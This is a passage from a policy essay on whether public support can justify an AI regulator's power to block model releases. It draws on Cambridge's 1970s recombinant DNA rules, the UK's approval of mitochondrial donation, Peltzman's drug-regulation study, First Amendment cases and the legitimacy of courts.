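Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, and in the mid-1970s some scientists feared that it might create new diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, graded laboratories by containment from P1 to P4, the most secure. When it issued its guidelines in June 1976, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university had advertised a public meeting about the building in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Then another paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. He wanted to know why Harvard couldn't do the work in a P4 laboratory somewhere with no neighbours.

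On 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT agreed to stop their P3 research, Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported, and the council later extended the moratorium. The council also asked for a review board to advise the city's health commissioner.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. He decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing and most had preconceived views. He also decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, because he expected the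 two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The health commissioner, who was the first chair, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women as voting members.

They were not quite a cross-section of the city. Two had served on the council, and a third, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that objected to scientists regulating themselves.

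The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, critics and laboratory technicians. It recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH required. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, and George Wald, a colleague who opposed it, both praised the board's work, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson thought, however, that one of its precautions would have been enough for P4 experiments.

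The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then passed the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci voted for them too but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every P3 experiment to use specially weakened organisms and each institution's safety committee to include a member from the community. It prohibited more dangerous experiments and let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules. Elected politicians, advised by a citizens' panel, thus gave an official the power to block research.

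Park and Thacher, writing in Science for the People's magazine, thought the board had shown that people without scientific training could judge experts. They had a political interest in saying so, but Meselson's praise supports their conclusion. They also thought the board depended on conditions that would be hard to repeat, especially the supply of local scientists willing to challenge Harvard and MIT. A panel on frontier models would have more trouble finding such people because so many of the best-informed experts work for the developers.

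It is less clear that the board spoke for Cambridge. Two councillors told Park and Thacher that many residents were suspicious of the research, and some people wanted to ban it. Eight members are too few to represent a city, even if officials choose them by lot. If 57 per cent of a population opposes something, most members of a random panel of eight will oppose it only about 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for a panel of 100. And once a panel has heard 75 hours of evidence, its members may no longer think like their neighbours. Defenders of public backing have to decide whether they mean the opinion people hold now or the one they would hold after studying the question. A panel is evidence of informed opinion, but the practical claim depends on current opinion, because legislators hear from the people who didn't attend.

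### What happened to the Cambridge rules

The rules made scientists' work harder. Until Harvard's laboratory was ready, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or further away. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city prohibited experiments that the NIH allowed. The research later proved much safer than its critics had feared.

Strong public feeling had created the city's 1977 rules, but public attention soon faded. By 1979 the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Scheffler found that the city had accidentally repealed the rules in a 1978 ordinance, and that this was discovered only when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked in 1980 about opening a laboratory.

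Biogen then helped the city to restore and revise the rules. Its managers could have gone elsewhere, but they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Another company, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, Somerville refused a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. Lenders and landlords later asked for proof that a biotechnology firm had passed the city's review. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted their own regulations.

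This evidence supports a version of the practical claim that its defenders seldom mention, which is that public backing can make a regulator's approvals last, as well as its refusals. A company may accept stricter rules in return for a lasting approval. An AI developer might likewise prefer a demanding regulator whose licences the public trusts to a lenient one that politicians might replace after the first accident. But Biogen had a reason to stay near two universities, while an AI developer that can serve customers from another country has less need to win over any particular city or state.

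### Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal diseases. In mitochondrial donation, doctors transfer the intended parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo with a donor's healthy mitochondria. The child has a small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter can pass on to her own children. British law did not allow clinics to offer the procedure, but a 2008 amendment let ministers permit it through regulations that both houses of Parliament had to approve.

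In 2012 ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. The authority held workshops where members of the public learned about the treatment and discussed it over more than one meeting. It also commissioned a representative survey, held open meetings, consulted patients and ran a questionnaire open to anyone. In March 2013 it told ministers that the public generally supported the treatment, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. Meanwhile, a separate panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence several times and found no sign that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments.

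The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the House of Lords agreed later that month. The authority could still refuse to allow treatment, because a clinic needed a licence from it and its approval for each patient. The authority waited for another scientific review before it invited applications in December 2016, and it licensed a clinic in Newcastle the next year. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies after the treatment.

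Public opinion was divided, and a politician could have cited a consultation to claim public backing for either side. When the Department of Health invited comments on its draft regulations in 2014, most responses were hostile. People who write to a government department have often joined a campaign, so this doesn't show that most of the country was opposed.

The British process divided the work sensibly. Scientists assessed the danger, the public discussed whether the treatment was acceptable, elected politicians changed the law and a regulator decided individual cases. The same division would suit AI, where the level of risk that justifies a block depends on values as well as evidence. But the British process took just over three years from the ministers' request to the vote in Parliament, and a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Public dialogue could help to set the acceptable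 level of risk, but it would be too slow for judging each new model against it.

### Citizens' panels on AI

The public exercises on AI held since 2025 have given participants much less influence. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum, involving companies such as Meta and Microsoft, where members of the public discussed how AI agents should behave. That year OpenAI ran an exercise closer to a survey than a panel. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and changed some of its written rules for the models as a result. In both cases the companies decided what to do with the participants' views.

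No citizens' panel appears to have had the power to stop or delay the release of an AI model in 2025 or 2026, and none of the laws, bills and company rules described earlier would create a panel with that power. The Cambridge board had no blocking power either, but it advised a council that did, while a moratorium was in place, and the council adopted its proposals. A forum has a weaker position when it advises a company that is free to release its product at any time.

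Timing limits what a panel could do under the current proposals. The Cambridge board needed more than four months, but a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days, so a panel couldn't usefully review one. It could instead recommend, every two years or so, how much risk the commerce secretary should tolerate, or advise on whether to keep renewing a long block.

### Can a majority authorise a check on itself?

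The objection to this view is that public backing is circular as a source of authority, because a body that can act only with the majority's approval can't check the majority. If a law required majority approval for every block, the Model Safety Commission could not block Larkspur, because 57 per cent of the public opposed the block. It could block only systems that most people already wanted off the market, and an elected legislature could do that without a commission.

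The usual reply is that the public backs the institution and not each decision. Someone can support a body's power to block systems and still object to a particular block. In the Larkspur example, 70 per cent of people wanted a public body to be able to block unsafe systems, and they presumably knew that it might one day block something they liked. Courts and central banks depend on this kind of support.

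This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it requires the public to support the commission's use of the power, not just the existence of the power. Although 70 per cent wanted somebody to hold the power, only 44 per cent trusted the commission to use it. That is a majority of those with an opinion (54 per cent) but not of the public. A defender of the commission would have to explain why people who answered "don't know" shouldn't count. If they should, the reply fails in the case it was meant to explain.

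Public support for an institution can also run out. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public supports a commission, that each unpopular block lowers that support by 4 points, that a year without one restores 2 points, and that legislators will override the commission once support falls below half. The commission can issue two unpopular blocks in its first year and still have 52 per cent support, but a third would reduce it to 48. It can therefore resist the majority occasionally, but it has to limit its unpopular decisions, and it may let a dangerous model through because it has already blocked two others that year.

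A legislature could reduce this pressure by asking the public to renew the commission's powers at fixed intervals, for example in a referendum every five years, and by making an override difficult in between. The commission could then keep its powers through a brief drop in public support. But a body that holds its powers for a fixed term after a formal vote has something very like a mandate, so public backing becomes a way of renewing that mandate and is no longer a rival source of authority.

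### When opinion changes, and who changes it

Public opinion in Cambridge changed a lot in a few years. Overflow crowds attended the hearings of 1976, but when Biogen applied to expand in 1982, nobody came to object. Even Vellucci had dropped his opposition, because the companies would bring jobs and taxes. If the city had adjusted its rules month by month to match public opinion, they would have been too strict at first and too lax later. This pattern could be dangerous with AI, because people may get used to the technology while it becomes more capable.

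The board's experience suggests that public opinion can become more settled with time and evidence. The council split 5 to 4 over the moratorium but was unanimous seven months later, after the board had reported. Time magazine praised the citizens for ignoring "political demagoguery" and mastering the subject. But this depended on the moratorium, in which Harvard and MIT agreed not to start P3 work while the board deliberated. A regulator would need the power to suspend AI deployments temporarily to give the public the same chance to consider the evidence.

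Companies have strong reasons to manipulate public opinion, and they can use their products to do it. In 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed customers how few cars they would supposedly find if Mayor Bill de Blasio limited its growth. The city dropped the plan within days, though it adopted a cap three years later. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. Their calls swamped the switchboards, but the House of Representatives passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 the following week. Such campaigns don't always work, but a regulator whose right to act depended on public support would lose that right whenever one did. A regulator acting under a statute would keep its right to act even if a campaign made it unpopular.

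Whoever organises a panel can influence it too, by choosing the members, the witnesses or the question. Sullivan instructed the Cambridge board to consider only public health, so it could ask whether an organism might escape, but not whether genetic engineering was a good idea or who would profit from it. That limit may have been sensible, and the board itself said the larger issues lay outside its task. But an AI company that sponsored a panel could set a similarly narrow question and then advertise the answer as public consent.

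### People whom the majority leaves out

A majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. When Biogen wanted to open its laboratory, the people most at risk lived nearby in East Cambridge, where wooden sewer pipes more than a century old leaked into basements. A former member of the review board said at the hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". The rest of the city could have outvoted them. Under the moral claim, they seem to deserve a special say because they bore most of the risk, but if every neighbourhood could refuse, a city might never find a place for anything hazardous.

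Small groups can also lose from a block. Researchers estimated in 2015 that mitochondrial donation might help with about 150 births a year in the United Kingdom. The families concerned could never have outvoted a hostile majority and were lucky that most politicians sympathised. Blind people who use an AI system to describe their surroundings would be in the same position if the public wanted it withdrawn for an unrelated reason. Public backing for the institution doesn't help such groups much, because the majority chooses the institution as well. They need legal rights that a court will enforce regardless of public opinion.

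People abroad have no vote. In 1976 the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee tried to play down the danger to Cambridge by saying that an escaped organism could travel anywhere. If he was right, Cambridge's residents had no better claim to decide than anyone else on Earth. The same reasoning applies to an American model that could help someone attack a hospital in Nairobi. Blocking a model can also affect foreigners, and the Fable 5 order specifically targeted them. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even unanimous support in the United States would come from a small minority of the people at risk.

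Abiri thinks that people in different countries will rarely accept a single set of global rules, and suggests that each country add its own rules to a common base. That would give Kenyans a say over how companies offer a model in Kenya, but not over whether an American regulator lets a company release a model that criminals anywhere can download. The regulator could at least invite foreign governments to submit evidence, and publish its replies. This would let those governments be heard, which is much less than the authorisation that the moral claim requires.

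## The view that no body should hold a general veto

Opponents of a general veto think that no legal authority, technical expertise or public support could entitle officials to keep AI models off the market until the officials approve them. Most would let companies release models first and hold them responsible for any harm afterwards. The argument became urgent in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release new models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

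### Favouritism and capture

A company that needs a permit has a reason to please whoever grants it. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) argues that technical decisions would therefore become political. It cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the government would have had far more leverage if it could easily have delayed all the company's new models. Officials could also use permits to influence models' output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials might start by asking for concessions that serve the public and end by restricting speech.

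Permits can suit the largest companies. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, notes that OpenAI can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Something similar seems to have happened with medicines. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major factor in making drug development costlier and riskier, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act because they would cover only very large models or developers.

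Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, believe that the US executive already has a general veto. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the 2026 arrangements a "licensing system in disguise", although the June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Londoño complains that nobody outside the government knows what made models such as Fable 5 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He also dislikes the FDA's approval process, but thinks it at least ties decisions to specific risks and gives companies some predictability.

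In a later article, the Cato Institute reported that Emil Michael, vice-chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, had said the government would probably use export controls again if a company did not "cooperate". The criticism is not only libertarian, since the left-leaning Center for American Progress also describes the system as de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Cato goes too far in claiming that companies have no recourse, because they can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, and a federal judge paused Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

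### Are models speech?

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases the free-speech argument first on the rights of people who use a model, citing Supreme Court cases that protect a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the reader's rights, so Barthold concludes that it doesn't matter whether a machine can be a speaker. He also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and limit a model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show as expression, although Justice Barrett suggested that the answer might differ if an algorithm made the choices with little human direction.

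Courts have settled only part of this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that blocked a model because it could break into networks would make the same argument.

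The best-known ruling on AI output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. But she limited this to the case's early stage and let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. The case later settled, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether AI output is speech.

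If models count as speech, a licence required before release would be hard to defend in American courts, which presume that a prior restraint, a restriction that stops expression before it happens, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concede that restricting the open release of a model would be a prior restraint, even though they want the government to be able to constrain dangerous AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers produced by training. The First Amendment binds only American governments, but the worry behind it applies elsewhere, as China's rules on political content show.

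### Losses that nobody sees

Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for delaying something useful. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay answering Hassett, cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the patients who died in the meantime, most of whom didn't know that a pill might have saved them.

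This can make an honest official too cautious. Suppose the official shares Ana's view that the harm would be 9 times the benefit, so a block is justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10 per cent. If she gets the full blame for harm but hears only a fifth of the complaints about lost benefits, she will act as if the threshold were about 2 per cent (0.2/9.2). She will then block a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, although releasing it would be better.

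People do notice some losses. In 1988 more than 1,000 protesters gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, and users of Fable 5 knew what they had lost. The bias towards caution should therefore be weaker in a body that recalls popular models than in one that refuses licences to models nobody has tried.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug amendments

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure such losses by studying the amendments that made American companies prove that a new drug worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical substances a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales,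 spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. Projected forward, the model gave 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain lent some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Fewer new drugs would be a good result if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that false claims had been fooling doctors and patients before 1962. If they had, demand for new drugs would have dropped as people learned better, but the drugs' prices and market shares changed little between one year and four years after launch. He then estimated consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay for the drugs minus what they did pay. He calculated that the amendments cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and saved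 them much less on useless drugs. He put the net effect at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

One of Peltzman's checks against expert opinion was less favourable to his results. Using the American Medical Association's reviews, he counted 16 doubtful drugs among 80 from 1960–62, but 9 among 94 from 1964–70. He argued that waste on doubtful drugs was about the same fraction of the benefits in both periods.

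Peltzman's weakest assumption is that people find out within four years whether a drug works. Many illnesses pass on their own, so doctors and patients can keep crediting a useless pill. A government review of drugs that came onto the market between 1938 and 1962 suggests that this was common. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which he largely left out because his data on them gave conflicting results. It is also doubtful that the amendments caused the entire fall in new drugs, since his model used only 15 years of data.

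*Peltzman Revisited*, a later working paper, examined two cases in which the government made approval easier. After a 2017 law reduced barriers to generic drugs, more competitors entered the market and prices fell, and these gains outweighed some lost innovation. The paper also found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. This supports the claim that delay is harmful, but the FDA still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the vaccines are better evidence for having a fast regulator than for having no regulator.

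The 1973 study's most important limit for AI is that its analysis is, in Peltzman's words, "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", although he reported that a longer study of such drugs made the amendments look worse. His method would suit a law about the quality of chatbots, because users can soon tell whether a chatbot writes good code. It would reveal little about a model that serves everyone well until somebody uses it to make a virus.

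### Why popularity is no answer

Polls showing support for blocking unsafe AI don't answer these objections, because a majority can support an unjust restriction. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), which Barthold cites, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio industrial town's ban on door-to-door leafleting. The ban may well have been popular, since many residents worked at night and slept by day, but the Court objected that it replaced each householder's judgement with the community's. Residents who wanted no visitors could put up a sign, but they had no right to decide for their neighbours.

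If one neighbour's dislike of a leaflet doesn't justify stopping someone from reading it, a thousand neighbours' dislike doesn't either. Public loyalty to the institution that enforces the ban doesn't justify the ban, since people can be loyal to a censor. A defender of public backing might reply that people want protection from attacks, not control over what others read. That is a good reply when a model endangers third parties, but then the danger justifies the restriction, and would do so even if most people didn't care. Public support could still matter to who should judge the danger, which is a different question from whether the restriction is just.

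Critics of a veto have to accept the same reasoning when the public agrees with them. The 57 per cent of people who wanted Larkspur released can't make it right to expose hospital patients to an attack.

### Liability, disclosure and audits

Lyons would rely mainly on lawsuits. As people sued over actual injuries, courts would learn which designs cause harm, and industry standards would follow. He also expects companies to police themselves, as Anthropic did when it withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 and let selected companies use it to improve their defences. But a rival short of money might have chosen differently.

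Another option is to punish harmful uses. In a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) recommended using existing laws on fraud, defamation and discrimination rather than special rules for AI. These laws leave a model available to everyone who uses it honestly. They work less well against a foreign hacking group that the police can't reach.

Governments could also regulate the companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would apply rules to any developer that spends enough on AI research, whatever the properties of its models. Auditors could then look for dangers that a test of one model would miss, such as an employee who might sabotage a safety system. In a newsletter carried by Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave a related reason to doubt release vetoes. She said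 many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would only lengthen the time in which outsiders can't examine the models. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so a legislature could combine their approach with a veto.

Compulsory disclosure is the mildest alternative to a veto, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that it may itself violate the First Amendment. Character Technologies raised a similar objection to liability, arguing that free speech barred the lawsuit against it. If critics of a veto won the free-speech argument outright, they could therefore lose the remedies they want in its place. Castro partly avoids this problem by accepting liability for fraud, incitement and other established exceptions to free-speech protection,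 but instructions for making a virus may not fit any of them.

### Harms that nobody can compensate

Liability works badly when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't buy the safeguard.

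Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers could cover. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the risk in advance. His proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe does. No payment can compensate the dead, and their families might be unable to prove that a terrorist would have failed without the model.

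Castro doubts that a block would prevent such harms, because attackers could turn to foreign models, and he would rather repair insecure software. His argument is stronger the closer foreign models are to the blocked one. A block achieves little if they are level with it, but if they are a year behind, hospitals gain a year to fix their networks.

### A narrow veto

A veto that covered only catastrophic risks and required a judge's approval would answer several of these objections. Most developers would need no permission, so start-ups would face little new paperwork and officials would have fewer favours to trade. Cato fears, among other things, that the government could punish a model for being "too woke", but it could not lawfully use this veto to do so. Londoño comes close to asking for such a veto, since he wants Congress to set criteria that "apply only to significant risks" and to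 place constitutional checks on regulators.

Such a veto would also be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's judge-only draft roughly follows that pattern, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't, so the Act would be more vulnerable if courts came to treat models as speech.

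A judge may be a weak check when the alleged danger is enormous. In 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He granted a temporary ban, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A judge who hears that a model might help kill thousands of people will probably be cautious too, and few people will blame the judge for the benefits they miss because the model was blocked.

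A narrow veto would also do little to prevent favouritism if the government kept its other powers. An official could still threaten a company with export controls or a supply chain label, and even a company that expected to win in court might give in because waiting for the ruling would do too much damage to its business.

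## How courts and central banks overrule majorities and keep their authority

A court that strikes down a popular law overrules a majority, and so does a central bank that raises interest rates when most borrowers want them cut. Voters elect neither Supreme Court justices nor central bankers, yet governments and companies usually comply with both. An AI regulator might hope for the same compliance, but legislatures can overrule a regulator more easily than they can overrule a constitutional court, and a regulator's results would be less visible to the public than a central bank's.

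### Bickel, Ely and Waldron

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the constitutional lawyer Alexander Bickel used the term "counter-majoritarian difficulty" for the problem that when the US Supreme Court strikes down a statute, a few appointed judges overrule representatives whom living voters chose. He defended the practice because he thought judges had the time and independence to hold a society to its lasting principles while legislators dealt with immediate pressures. But he wanted the Court to announce only principles that the public would come to accept fairly soon, and otherwise to use what he called the passive virtues, ways of not deciding such as declining to hear a case.

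A regulator seldom raises Bickel's difficulty in this form, because it acts under a law that a legislature passed and blocks a product that no legislature voted for. His defence of courts doesn't help a regulator much, because judges' training in reasoning about principle is no use in answering a factual question such as whether a model can help a novice make a virus. The passive virtues, a court's ways of avoiding a decision, are more useful, since a regulator can ask for another test or allow a limited release. But a licensing body that delays keeps the model off the market, whereas a court that declines to decide leaves the statute in force.

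John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) argued for a narrower role for courts. Ely compared a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, regardless of which team scores. He thought courts should keep elections and debate open, protect minorities whom the majority shuts out of politics, and leave most other choices about values to elected politicians.

Ely's argument best supports blocking an AI system against a majority's wishes when the system would corrupt the majority's own decisions, for example by impersonating thousands of voters in letters to Congress. His concern for people without political power also supports some protection for foreigners who could suffer an attack but can't vote in the country that allows the system's release. The argument gives little support for blocking a model that might help someone start a pandemic at home, since voters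 face that danger themselves and can debate it freely. It would be risky to let officials who serve an incumbent president decide which campaign tools the president's opponents may use. A partisan regulator is worse than none, so Ely's argument favours giving such cases to a court.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argued that courts in some societies should have no power to overrule majorities. He assumed a country with working democratic institutions and courts, whose citizens are generally committed to rights but disagree about what those rights require. He found the arguments about whether judges would reach better answers than legislators inconclusive, but thought the arguments about fair procedure strongly favored legislatures. Elections, he argued, give each citizen an equal say in settling the disagreement. A court also settles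 it by vote, but only the judges vote, so five US Supreme Court justices can overrule Congress even when the other four disagree.

*In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that Waldron's argument is incomplete, because even if courts are procedurally unfair, their decisions might be so much better that the unfairness is worth accepting. This reply is stronger for a testing laboratory than for a court. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into a network, while a legislature that voted on the question would be guessing. Judges have no comparable way to measure what free speech requires. Waldron's argument still applies to the choice of how much risk to accept, because a tester's opinion on that is worth no more than a voter's.

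Waldron also made this objection only to courts that can refuse to apply a statute, not to weaker forms of review like the United Kingdom's. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge there can declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament changes it.

### Reversing a regulator and reversing a court

Unless the US Supreme Court overrules itself, reversing one of its constitutional rulings ordinarily takes an amendment proposed by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratified by 38 of the 50 states. This last happened in 1971, when the Twenty-sixth Amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote in state elections after the Court had ruled that Congress couldn't. Congress needs only an ordinary statute to reverse an AI regulator's decision, like the one that kept saccharin on sale, though a president who sides with the regulator can veto it. In the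 United Kingdom, a simple majority in Parliament would be enough.

This difference resolves most of Bickel's and Waldron's concerns. A majority that dislikes a block can undo it by the usual democratic means, so the regulator needs less justification for overruling the majority.

The same difference leaves the regulator more dependent on public support in practice. A constitutional court that makes itself unpopular can often wait for the anger to pass, because its opponents can't get 38 states to ratify a constitutional amendment. A regulator lacks this protection if legislators turn against it. Evidence that courts survive unpopular decisions is therefore only limited reassurance for an AI regulator.

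### How long a court can hold out

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that the Supreme Court held out against majorities very often. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), he counted 78 cases over 167 years in which the Court had struck down provisions of federal law. Opinion polls didn't exist for most of that time, so he used the majorities in the House and Senate, together with the president, as a stand-in for a national majority.

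Dahl looked most closely at 38 cases in which the Court rejected a law within four years of its passage, when the politicians who had passed it were probably still in power. Twenty-three of these cases concerned major policies, and in 17 of those the politicians eventually got what they wanted. He attributed this to appointments. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in a four-year term, and presidents rarely choose people who oppose their main policies.

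"Eventually" could be a long time. Congress first restricted child labour in 1916, but the Court struck that law down in 1918, rejected a tax meant to achieve the same result in 1922, and accepted a new law only in 1941. Dahl noted that the Court's longest delays had protected employers of children and people who didn't want to pay income tax, which counts against the idea that judges defend the weak against the majority.

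His pattern depends on regular vacancies, but these have become less regular. No new justice joined the Court between 1994 and 2005. Justices also stay longer than they used to, so a majority can now outlast by decades the politicians who created it.

Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, compared the Court with public opinion. Each April from 2020 to 2025, they asked about 2,000 Americans how the Court should decide the term's most prominent cases, then placed the public and the justices on one ideological scale. In 2020 the Court was close to the average American. After Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg that autumn, it moved close to the average Republican. It was still well to the right in 2022, when it ended the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. It moved back towards the average American in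 2023, away again in 2024 and closer in 2025.

The conservative majority stayed the same from 2021, so appointments can't explain these later movements. The justices may have become more cautious after the reaction to *Dobbs*, or they may have taken cases on which the public happened to agree with them. Jessee and colleagues couldn't tell which. An AI regulator could respond to pressure in the same two ways, by being more lenient with popular models or by testing fewer of them. Testing fewer models would be harder to notice, because the regulator makes no controversial decision about a model it doesn't test. A statute could prevent this by requiring the regulator to test every model above a certain capability.

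Dahl's mechanism would work much faster on an American AI commission than on the Court. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss commissioners without waiting for a vacancy, so the commission couldn't hold out against a determined president for long. It would have a better chance against a company. Dahl thought the Court was most effective at limiting agencies, officials and states, and weakest against the coalition that ran the country. A developer with millions of happy customers is powerful, but it doesn't have a governing majority behind it unless it persuades Congress or the president to take its side.

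### Loyalty to a court before and after *Dobbs*

Asking people whether they approve of the Supreme Court mostly measures specific support. To measure diffuse support, the political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira asked what people would let politicians do to the Court. In surveys since the 1980s, they have asked whether people agree that it might be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions people disliked, that it should be less independent, or that it should lose its right to decide certain controversies. Someone who hates a ruling but rejects all these proposals has the kind of loyalty to the Court that matters when a legislature considers an override.

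For years, surveys of this kind found that unpopular rulings did the Court little lasting damage. Gibson and Nelson describe two explanations in *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court*. One is Easton's reservoir of goodwill. The other, positivity theory, stresses the symbols of justice that surround the Court's work. On that theory, people who see a story about a ruling they hate still see robes, a bench and a marble building, which remind them that courts are different from ordinary politics. A testing agency that announces a block in a press release has no comparable symbols.

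*Dobbs* was a hard test of this loyalty. In Gibson's data, 63 per cent of the public disapproved of the ruling, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) compared answers to three questions about diffuse support across five national surveys. In the three surveys from July 2020 to March 2021, between 25 and 32 per cent of people gave no supportive answers. That share was 45 per cent in July 2022, just after the ruling, and 41 per cent in February 2023, a drop too small to be statistically reliable.

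Each survey had different respondents, so the surveys can't show who changed their minds. But by 2023, people's opinion of *Dobbs* was much less closely related to their loyalty to the Court, and attitudes to the rule of law were the strongest predictor of that loyalty. Adding these attitudes and two other democratic values to the analysis raised the share of variation in loyalty it explained from 26 to 44 per cent. Gibson saw this as a possible sign that people's general commitment to democracy was rebuilding their loyalty, but he couldn't test the idea because he had no measure of those values from 2022.

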